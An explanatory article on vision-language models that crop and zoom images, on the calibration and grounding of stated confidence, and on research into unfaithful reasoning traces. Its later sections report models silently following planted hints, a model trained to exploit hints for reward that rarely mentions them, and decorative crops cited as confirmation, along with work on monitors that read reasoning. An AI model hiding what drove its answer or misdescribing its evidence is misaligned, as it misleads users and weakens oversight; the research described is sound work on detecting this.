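# Visible perceptual steps and the honesty of an AI model's confidence

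## Perceptual steps, stated confidence, and what "honest" and "persuasive" mean

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Early models processed an image once and then worked only in text. Many current models return to the image before they answer. They crop and enlarge a region, rotate the image, draw on it, or pass it to another program, such as an object detector, that returns a label or a measurement. Each of these actions is a perceptual step, meaning any action between the question and the answer that produces something to look at or read. Products show users some of these steps, and the answer sometimes comes with a statement of how confident the model is.

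A user who sees a perceptual step and a stated confidence will tend to assume that the step informed the confidence. If the model zoomed in on a sign and then said it was "90% sure", the 90% presumably reflects what the zoom showed. That may be true, but the model might also have given the same answer and the same 90% if the zoom had shown a blank wall, and the screen would look much the same in both cases. Finding out requires asking separately whether the step changed the answer, whether the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, whether that confidence depended on what the step revealed, and whether seeing the step helps people judge the answer.

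### A parking sign, from the question to "90% sure"

Suppose a user uploads a street photograph, 8,192 pixels wide and 5,464 high, and asks when the parking ban on a distant lamppost sign ends. The sign is 150 pixels wide, with digits about 25 pixels high, and reads "No parking 8 AM – 6 PM". Models are known to struggle with small print like this. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) gives a distant street sign as an example of the details that a model has to guess at if it misses them in a single glance.

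The software usually shrinks the photograph first. Models process an image in small square patches. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate that at 32 by 32 pixels per patch, a 45-megapixel photo would need about 44,000 tokens, the units of input a model handles. Most systems therefore cap the size. By the same paper's figures, a detail 50 pixels wide shrinks to about 15 at the 3.8-megapixel limit of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The digits on the parking sign would shrink from 25 pixels high to about 7, and at that size a 6 looks a lot like an 8.

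The cap varies a good deal between models. Current Claude models accept a long edge of up to 2,576 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a developer guide with a warning that resizing can make text less legible. For o3, OpenAI scales the shortest side down to 768 pixels, while its newer GPT-6 Astra can take a picture at its original dimensions up to 30,000 patches, or roughly 31 megapixels. So the reduced first look is common but not universal. (The 45-megapixel photo is too big even for Astra's full-size setting, and the interface would reject it.)

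From the reduced view, the model can find the sign but cannot determine the hour, so it generates a crop request, which is a short structured message to a tool. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) uses a format in which the request contains four numbers for the corners of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, a label for the object, and the index of the image to crop. Here the box might be 740, 420, 780, 470 and the label "parking sign".

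The tool cuts out that rectangle and returns it as an image. If the tool cuts it from the uploaded file, the image measures about 328 by 273 pixels and the digits are 25 pixels high again. Enlarging a crop from the reduced copy would only spread the same 7 pixels of digit height over more space. The returned image is added to the model's input, and the model generates more reasoning text ("the last digit is a 6"), then the answer, "6 PM. I'm 90% sure." The trace is the full record before the answer, including the reasoning text, tool call and returned image.

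Even with these steps, the final sentence may not depend on the crop. Parking bans often end at 6 PM, so a model can produce that answer from general knowledge.

### Where the practice came from, and what users see of it

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) announced that the models o3 and o4-mini could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. Researchers then trained open models to crop and zoom, including Pixel-Reasoner, DeepEyes, Chain-of-Focus and Mini-o3, which *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) places in the same line of work. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three groups: models that pick from a fixed set of tools, models that write their own image-processing code, and models that generate new pictures as intermediate steps. A generated picture is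 much weaker evidence than a crop. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that o3 and o4-mini could make redundant tool calls and could misread an image even when the tool calls had moved the reasoning in the right direction.

Users of current products mostly see summaries of the reasoning text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models only if they request it. OpenAI has a similar rule, and the "thought summaries" in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also shortened versions of the raw text. According to Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese-language guide of the same name, some of the model's intermediate content, including images, may have no text summary.

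These rules cover the interfaces that developers build on. The companies' own apps can differ. In a 2025 demonstration of o3, OpenAI showed entries marked "Analyzed image" next to a first-person summary about rotating and cropping a photo of a notebook. A developer can also supply the crop tool, as Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends for charts and dense images, and the developer's software then has the exact image that was returned to the model. So a user may see the real crop beside another model's paraphrase of the first model's interpretation of it. If the paraphrase omits a remark such as "this could also be an 8", the user has no way to know.

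### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in a number or in words. The model generates "I'm 90% sure" the same way it generates any other sentence. Stated confidence differs from the probabilities the model assigns internally to each token it produces. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) computed the confidence of robot-control models by averaging those internal probabilities. Users of chat products normally see only the stated confidence.

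Their definition of calibration works for either sort of number. If C is the confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers together. A single answer about a parking sign is either right or wrong, which isn't enough to tell whether 90% was the correct confidence.

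The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, weighting each band by its share of the answers. Here is an invented set of 20 answers, 13 of them right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
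|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15, an average gap of 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, where 0 would be perfect. Twenty answers are far too few for a reliable measurement. A model whose 80% answers are right 80% of the time will get exactly four out of five right in about 41% of batches of five, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show some error on a set this small.

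A second model might also get 13 of 20 right but give 65% confidence for every answer. All its answers then fall into one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so its ECE is 0, which looks better than the first model's 0.15. But its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for the 13 right answers and the 7 wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The second model always states the same confidence, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. The first model has 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which make 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 pairs and ties in 31, so the AUROC is (40 + 15.5) / 91, or about 0.61. The first model's confidence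 is therefore a weak signal of which answers are right.

Some measures, such as the Brier score, reward both calibration and what Zollo and Zemel call sharpness, meaning predictions that move away from the overall success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. On the toy data the two models score nearly the same, 0.235 for the first and 0.228 for the constant model. But relabelling the first model's 90% answers as 70% and its 60% answers as 40%, to match its actual accuracy, lowers its score to 0.205. Its confidence carried information about which answers were right, even though the labels were badly chosen. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so no relabelling could improve its score in this way.

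### Four properties that come apart

An answer like "6 PM, 90% sure" can go wrong in four ways, and any one of them can happen without the other three.

The first is faithfulness. A step is faithful if the model reports its content correctly and that content influences the answer in the way the trace suggests. Lin and colleagues found a plain failure by the model DeepEyes on a street photo of a woman holding up a TV remote as if to take a picture. The model zoomed in on the whole remote and then wrote that "the zoomed-in image confirms that the person is holding a smartphone". When the researchers gave it only that crop, in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The model could identify the remote from the crop, but it had based its original answer on what people usually hold up in the street.

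That answer was wrong, which makes the problem easy to see. It is harder to see when only faithfulness is missing. Suppose the street photograph is only 24 megapixels and the model receives it at full size. The model reads the parking sign correctly on the first look, with a confidence that fits the sign's legibility and proves accurate over many such answers. It then crops the sign anyway and writes that the crop settled the answer. If the crop were replaced with a picture of a tree, the model would still answer 6 PM at 90%. The crop is decorative, meaning that its content has no effect on the answer, but the user can still use it to check the digit.

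Calibration can also fail on its own. Suppose a model reads every crop correctly, answers accordingly, and lowers its stated confidence when the crop is blurred, but that confidence is always 20 points too high. It states 95% where it is right 75% of the time, and 70% where it is right half the time. The steps are faithful, the confidence responds to the picture, and users can still check the sign for themselves, but anyone who trusts the 95% will overestimate the chance that the answer is right.

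Confidence in an answer is grounded if it would have been different had the evidence in that particular case been different. A different sign does not always call for a different percentage. If the sign had clearly read 8 PM, a good model would answer "8 PM, 90% sure", but its confidence in *6 PM* should drop sharply. If mud had covered the last digit, no answer should get 90%. A model that outputs "6 PM, 90% sure" for all three signs has ungrounded confidence, even when the sign does read 6 PM.

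Lin and colleagues make this kind of comparison for answers, using what they call contrast sets. A contrast set asks one question about several versions of a photo that differ only in the small region with the evidence, and each version has its own correct answer. The versions of the parking sign could read 6, 8 and 10 PM. A model that ignores the region has the same chance of saying "6 PM" whichever version it sees, and the same is true of the other two answers, so its accuracies on the three versions add up to at most 1. Its chance of getting all three right is then at most (1/3)³, or about 4%, and it is zero if the model always gives the same answer. A model that reads the sign can get all three right. Recording the stated confidence as well, and adding a muddy version, would make this a test of grounded confidence.

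A model can have the other three properties and lack this one if it reads its crops faithfully but sets its confidence by the type of question. Suppose it gives 90% confidence for shop names and 60% for parking signs, and these match its actual accuracy over many photographs. It is calibrated, and it even has a decent AUROC, because shop-name answers are right more often and get the higher number. But it gives 60% for a parking sign whether the crop is sharp or blurred. Good calibration and good ranking across a mixed set of questions therefore don't prove that the confidence came from the picture.

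The fourth property is whether a step is informative, meaning that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the sign is in Georgian script, which the user cannot read. The model reads the crop, its answer depends on the crop, and its confidence is calibrated and grounded. The user sees a sharp picture of some letters, which looks equally convincing whether the model has read them correctly or confused two similar ones, so this user cannot use it to check the answer. A user who can read the script might catch the mistake at once from the same picture.

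"Honest" can be defined without assuming anything about what a model intends. A stated confidence is honest if it is calibrated, meaning right on average, and grounded, meaning based on the evidence. A trace is honest if its steps are faithful. The trace with the decorative crop from the 24-megapixel photo is therefore dishonest, even though the confidence stated at the end is honest. The model that rates questions by type has an honest trace, but its confidence is only half honest because it is calibrated without being grounded.

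### Persuasive steps and informative steps

A persuasive step makes people accept an answer more often, whether or not the answer is right. To see how this differs from an informative step, imagine an experiment in which people see 200 answers from a model, 100 right and 100 wrong, and accept or reject each one. One group sees no crops, and two other groups each see a different kind of crop.

| What people see | Right answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Correct decisions, of 200 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
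|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crops | 70 | 40 | 130 | 64% |
| Crops that only persuade | 85 | 55 | 130 | 61% |
| Crops that inform | 85 | 30 | 155 | 74% |

A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. With the crops that only persuade, people accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The number of correct decisions stays at 130, and the answers people accept are slightly less likely to be right. Overreliance, which is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, rises from 40 cases to 55. With the informative crops, people accept 15 more right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones, so correct decisions rise from 130 to 155.

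The right-answer column is the same for both groups with crops. Researchers could not distinguish the two kinds of crop by showing people only right answers, or by asking only how much they trusted the model.

The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the model is right. If the acceptance rates stay the same but the model is right 900 times out of 1,000, people make 630 + 60 = 690 correct decisions without crops and 765 + 45 = 810 with the merely persuasive crops. The crops raise the total only because they push people toward accepting, which is usually correct with this model. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would make 900 correct decisions, and a label reading "this model is usually right" might help as much as the crops do. People with the persuasive crops catch 45 of the model's 100 errors, compared with 60 for people who see no crops.

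## How much each kind of step should change confidence

A perceptual step should raise confidence in an answer only if its result was more likely with the answer right than with the answer wrong. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.6 becomes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | answer right) / P(result | answer wrong)

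The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, confidence should not change, however sharp the returned image looks.

In a simplified version of the parking sign example, the ban ends at either 6 PM or 8 PM. From the shrunken photograph and general knowledge, the model starts with a confidence of 0.6 in 6 PM. It then crops the sign and reads the digit, which together work as a detector, just as a separate program would. This detector reports a 6 in 90% of cases where the digit is a 6 (its hit rate) and in 30% of cases where it is an 8 (its false-alarm rate). These rates are invented, and real ones vary by model and task. A report of 6 has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.5 and the confidence to 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. A report of 8 has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7, and would cut the confidence in 6 PM from 0.6 to about 0.18.

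On average, a step should leave a rational observer's confidence unchanged. The detector reports a 6 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which raises confidence from 0.60 to 0.82. Otherwise, confidence falls to 0.18. The average is 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18, or 0.60 again. This holds for any step, so if confidence goes up after every crop, whatever the crop shows, the model is updating incorrectly.

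### What a step can add

As with the parking sign, a crop from the original file adds information when it restores detail lost in resizing. More reasoning is a poor substitute for that detail. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports a vendor's test in which GPT-5.5 scored 65.2% on a visual benchmark at low image detail and 79.0% at the automatic setting, although it reasoned 1.6 times as much at low detail. If the model already has the photograph at full size, a crop adds no new information, though it may still help if the model overlooked that region.

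A model produces its sketches and generated images itself, so if it has taken the digit for a 6, it will draw a 6 whether the sign has a 6 or an 8. The drawing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. It can still help the model compute, the way writing figures in a column helps a person add. *SelfThinker* (2026) measured the effect of such helper images on 1,092 visual-search questions. ThinkMorph-7B's score fell from 45.9% to 39.7% without its helper image, while one of the paper's own models scored 99.0% with the image and 98.9% without. On questions like these, using a helper image could justify about six points more confidence for ThinkMorph, but the image's agreement with its answer could not justify a further increase.

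When a model uses a detector, text reader or search engine, it takes in that tool's errors along with its evidence. A high hit rate alone is little reason for confidence, since a detector that reports a 6 for 90% of 6s and 90% of 8s is useless for telling them apart. The kind of error also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible than when it doesn't, even if both errors are equally frequent. A text reader that confuses 6 with 8 is therefore a bad choice for a model that also confuses them, and probably a worse one than a text reader that occasionally returns gibberish.

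*See It, Say It, Sorted* tested a small visual checker that steps in when a model is uncertain about the next word. It stepped in on 263 of 405 questions. Of those 263 answers, 31 went from wrong to right, 2 went from right to wrong, and 191 stayed wrong. The share of right answers among these rose from 16% to 27%. That is a real improvement on hard cases, but going through this checker does not justify 90% confidence in an answer. In 59 of the 191 failures, the mistake was purely in the textual reasoning, where visual evidence could not help.

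Code that measures or counts is exact about whatever input it receives. If the model misreads the ten-hour parking ban as 8 AM to 8 PM, a program will correctly calculate 12 hours from the wrong times. When the model supplies the numbers, confidence in the result can hardly exceed confidence in the numbers. If a calculation needs two independent readings, each with an 85% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only about 72%. Code that works directly on the pixels, for example by counting separate dark shapes, uses a different method from the model, so its agreement with the model's count is stronger evidence than a matching recount by the model.

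### A second look at the same pixels

Suppose the model, now at 0.82, crops the sign again and reads a 6 again. *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (Chen, Chen and Luximon, 2026) points out that the same box on the same image always returns an identical picture. If the model also reads identical pictures identically, the second 6 was certain as soon as the first appeared, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 0.82. Treating the second reading as independent evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 3 once more, to 13.5, and raise confidence to 0.93.

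Real cases will often lie between pure repetition and a fresh attempt. If the second reading repeats the first one 50% of the time and is a fresh attempt otherwise, the probability of another 6 is 0.95 when the digit is a 6 and 0.65 when it is an 8. The ratio is about 1.46, which raises confidence to 0.87.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. In the table, dependence is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The last column applies their weights to a starting confidence of 50%.

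| Dependence | Worth, in independent reports | Confidence after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

When measurement errors are normally distributed, k measurements with correlation ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred crops are worth less than two independent measurements.

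Some current models can do this discounting when the prompt tells them how dependent the reports are. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within about 0.002 of the exact weights at the two middle levels, but Claude Haiku 5.5, with its thinking mode off, gave three copies of a single report a weight of 2.9 instead of 1. A blanket rule to count each source once made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. In a visual trace, nobody tells the model how dependent its readings are, so its likely error is to overcount them. In tests adapted from cognitive psychology, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to treat the volume of evidence as its strength.

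Repeated readings by one model are probably highly dependent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that are easy for people and were chosen because earlier models had failed on them. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and it got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions. If its errors had been independent, four tries would have removed nearly all of them. Claude Fable 5.2 went from 93.4% on a single try to 95.3% with four.

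Those figures cover text questions as well as pictures. About 58% of the questions included an image, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second model put the perceptual share at 72%.

Extra reasoning did little for perception. Kelly and colleagues scored models on how often they got all 16 answers right when given four similar questions four times each. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 29.7 points for logical deduction, 5.7 for reading text in images and 1.9 for counting objects. Some models were large exceptions. On vision, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20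 points and Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14. Still, for most of these models, longer reasoning about the same picture should raise confidence only a little. The models had no tools in this test, so it doesn't show whether cropping the images would have fixed the errors.

Asking a different model should raise confidence less than an independent check would, because models fail many of the same questions. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the other three variants caused few errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that all eight of its models failed the same 461 of 2,876 perception questions in all three runs, a count made before it updated its GPT-6 Astra results. These counts don't measure how often models would mislead a user by agreeing, because models can give different wrong answers to the same question.

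A second crop within one trace is also weaker evidence because the model reads it after writing "the last digit is a 6". *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats samples that branch from a shared stretch of reasoning as correlated, unlike fresh samples from the same prompt. Reading the crop in a new conversation would remove the influence of the earlier answer, but the model's blind spots would remain.

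### Where the model looks, and when it stops

The false-alarm rate depends on how the model chooses its crops. A model asked whether there is a trash can in a street scene will probably zoom in on whatever looks most like one in the reduced view. This is a sensible way to search, but it will turn up many lookalikes. If the false-alarm rate for these crops is 60% instead of 30%, a positive reading has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and a confidence of 0.6 should rise to 0.69 instead of 0.82.

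Stopping at the first success has a similar effect when the user can't see the failures. A model might have three separate photographs of the parking sign, with independent errors, and look through them until one reads as a 6. Its chance of finding one is 0.999 if the digit is a 6 and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 if the digit is an 8. The ratio is about 1.52, so a user who sees only the successful crop should be 0.70 confident that the digit is a 6.

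When the whole trace is visible, confidence doesn't need to be corrected for the stopping rule. A 6 on the first look still justifies 82% confidence, even if the model would have kept searching after an 8. Two readings of 8 followed by a 6 give odds of 1.5 × 1/7 × 1/7 × 3, or about 0.09, which is a confidence of 8%. A summary that omits the two 8s, or a final confidence that ignores them, is misleading.

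*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* found that in 83.7% of cases DeepEyes had inferred its final answer before it saw the first crop, which makes this kind of selection more likely. For one question, DeepEyes wrote that a cart was green, chose the matching option, and only then zoomed in. The figure doesn't show that the crops had no influence, because some of those early answers were presumably right and a fair look at the crops would have left them unchanged.

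### How a wrong crop or reading carries forward

*Reliable Thinking with Images* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes two sources of error: a model may crop the wrong thing, or crop the right thing and misread it. In one example, a model mistook a stone pillar for a trash can and zoomed in on it, then recognised the mistake but still gave a wrong answer. In another, the model found both a tram and a black car but misjudged the perspective and put the car on the wrong side.

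A model's final confidence should account for both the chance that it cropped the wrong region and the chance that it misread the right one. If a model crops the right region 80% of the time and reads a right crop correctly 90% of the time, that route gives a correct answer in 72% of cases. On a question with four options, lucky guesses after a wrong crop add 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points, so the model should report 77% confidence. If it reports 90%, it has ignored the chance that its crop was wrong. A test that scores only the answer can't detect lucky guesses, which is why *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also checks whether the model looked at the relevant region.

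A small visual error can change the final answer. In one example from *See It, Say It, Sorted*, the model had to find the first ship from the left without a cockpit. It leaned toward describing the second ship as blue, when the ship was white. That mistake would have led it to confuse the ship with a different boat that had no cockpit, and to answer "second" instead of "third". Errors can also cancel out. In both cases where the checker made a right answer wrong, the model had started from a false visual fact and guessed correctly. Correcting the fact exposed a later mistake in the reasoning.

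Li and colleagues try to catch bad crops by sampling up to 32 traces, discarding those where the model's word-by-word probabilities show the most uncertainty, and taking a weighted vote among the rest. On questions about object attributes, Qwen3-VL Thinking scored 85.2% with this method and 80.0% with a plain majority vote. On the hardest questions of another benchmark, both methods scored 30.2%. This kind of filter can't remove a mistake the model makes confidently every time.

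### Whether a confirming look is worth anything

A look that leaves the answer unchanged can still have been worth taking, because a different result would have changed the answer. Before the crop, the model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers 6 PM. If it crops and follows the reading, it is right when the digit is a 6 and it reads 6 (0.54) or the digit is an 8 and it reads 8 (0.28), for a total of 82%. That gain makes the crop well worth taking, even though it confirms the first answer 66% of the time.

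If the model starts at 0.95 confidence in 6 PM, the same crop can't change its answer, because a reading of 8 would still leave 6 PM more likely, at 0.73. Looking at the crop can't improve accuracy, but it moves confidence to either 0.98 or 0.73, which matters to a driver who will park there only if the model is at least 90% sure.

Chen and colleagues measured the value of extra looks by replaying searches from the same point with and without the look. Of 883 looks that a model had chosen to take, 31.6% left it better off after a small penalty for looking. The other two-thirds were not necessarily mistakes, since a look worth taking can easily just confirm the answer. Of 979 decisions to stop, 93.8% were safe. A well-run search would take looks where the answer is likely to change, but the model's own estimate of that likelihood barely identified the useful ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, where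 chance is 0.5.

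## What research on written reasoning shows about stated and actual causes

DeepEyes wrote that a crop confirmed a smartphone, although the crop accurately showed a TV remote. Researchers have studied such sentences for longer in text-only models. These models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and readers naturally assume that the written steps caused the answer. To test this, researchers change something in the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

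### Two tests from 2023

In one test, Turpin and colleagues planted a cue by always putting the correct option in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked up the pattern and answered B, but according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), their explanations never mentioned it. When the pattern led to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for that option. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the researchers compared similar questions that differed in the planted cue. The cue changed the answers but never appeared in the reasoning, so the written steps can't have been the whole cause.

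A user could give such a cue by accident, by adding "I think it says 8 PM" to the question about the parking sign. If the model then switches from 6 PM to 8 PM and writes only that the digit has two closed loops, the trace leaves out the user's comment as a cause of the switch.

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and had Claude models answer from the altered text. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half made no difference to the answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models could often still get the right answer after an early stop or an inserted error, though Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the effect varied a lot between tasks. It also varied with model size, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*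 reports that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can reveal written steps that don't affect the answer, and planting a cue can reveal causes that the reasoning leaves out. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a user's remark makes the model misread a 6 as an 8, the answer depends on the written reading, but the reasoning doesn't mention the remark.

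### How often models disclose a planted cue

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the planted-cue test to models trained to reason at length. It added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length does not indicate candour. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

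Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A case counted only if the answer changed to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of text:

| Hint | Answers it changed | Share where the reasoning disclosed it |
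|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models disclosed improper hints, such as a stolen answer key, most often and social hints, such as a professor's opinion, least often. A user's guess about what an image shows is much more like a social hint, so models may be less likely to disclose its influence. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

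These percentages vary with the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible changes to the model account for the gap. Young also tried a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. This method put disclosure of the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues its way to C, the keyword search counts that as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 may well not.

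Someone who sees only a model's final answer would miss most of its disclosures about the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### Reasoning that the model needs

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from these results. Its argument, in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

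1. Written reasoning is a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated work. It was never a full report of everything that influenced the answer.
2. If a model can take in a hint in one forward pass, the single run of the network that produces a token, it has no need to write about the hint. Silence about easy hints is therefore unsurprising.
3. If a model can't use a hint without working it out in writing, some information about that work has to appear in the text.
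4. Many of the behaviours that developers most want to catch, such as planned sabotage, are probably complicated enough to need writing.
5. So a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch much of that behaviour, even when the reasoning leaves out simpler influences.

To test the second and third premises, METR first had to deal with lucky guesses. When it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA without hints, the model got 52 questions wrong the first time but answered 16 of them correctly the second time. If a test included correct hints, it could mistake such answers for cases where the model used a hint without saying so. This is less of a problem for Young's test, because its hints pointed to wrong options. METR therefore used hard maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added clues of varying difficulty and a prompt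 that pushed the models to use them.

With easy clues, the models often failed to disclose that they had used them. But when the clues were too hard to use without written work, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 where a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. OpenAI's o3, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs where a model used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs where it didn't. METR acknowledges that its unusual prompts probably made the clues easier to detect.

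Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it picked the same wrong option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. It was at most 5 points for hints that required arithmetic, such as "(X + D) mod 4", which gives option C when letters are numbered from A = 0. The result doesn't show whether the models were unable to follow such hints silently or ignored them. For the closed models, developers receive summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and these may leave out some mentions of the hints.

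In a further experiment, Dhoot and Hao found little or no relation between how much a model needed written work to decode a hint and how often it concealed the hint. Models often wrote out steps they could have done silently. This helps monitoring, but training could remove the behavior because the models don't need it.

METR's argument is least reassuring for steps like reading a crop. A model can usually read a large, clear digit in one pass, so it has no need to write down what influenced the reading. Adding up lengths from five crops is more likely to need written work. METR's looser definition of faithfulness also allows some false attributions. Under that definition, a model can claim it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and still count as faithful, as long as the calculation is there. This is reasonable for catching hidden calculations, but a user who reads "the crop confirms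 it" needs to know whether the reading came from the crop.

Reasoning that omits an influence on the answer may also be incomplete rather than irrelevant. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gave three small models a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a different option from the one they had first chosen. It showed that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. For instance, the model may write more about the facts that favour the professor's option. Such reasoning affects the answer, but it is poor support for high confidence. If the user's remark pushed the reading from 6 to 8, the new reading partly reflects the remark and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

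### Right answers with false descriptions

A model that works with images can also describe something that isn't there. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Journey Before Destination*. They split written reasoning into sentences that describe the image and sentences that draw conclusions, then had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each description was true. Claude first wrote its own description of the image, which brought its labels slightly closer to those of two human annotators on 300 examples. It matched the annotators very well on which sentences were descriptions (a correlation of 0.93) but only moderately on which descriptions were false (0.69).

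The table gives the results for four 7-billion-parameter models on MMVP, a set of 300 visual questions. The last two columns give the results when Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false descriptions and the model rewrote them before continuing.

| Model | False descriptions | Right answers | False descriptions after rewriting | Right answers after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% | 2.3% | 47.7% |
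| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 37.3% |

OpenVLThinker had the highest share of false descriptions and the most right answers, while MM-Eureka had the lowest share and the fewest right answers. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but ranking these four by how often their descriptions were true would not have ranked them by accuracy. The paper also gives examples of ThinkLite-VL reaching the right answer after a false description, and of a true description followed by a wrong answer.

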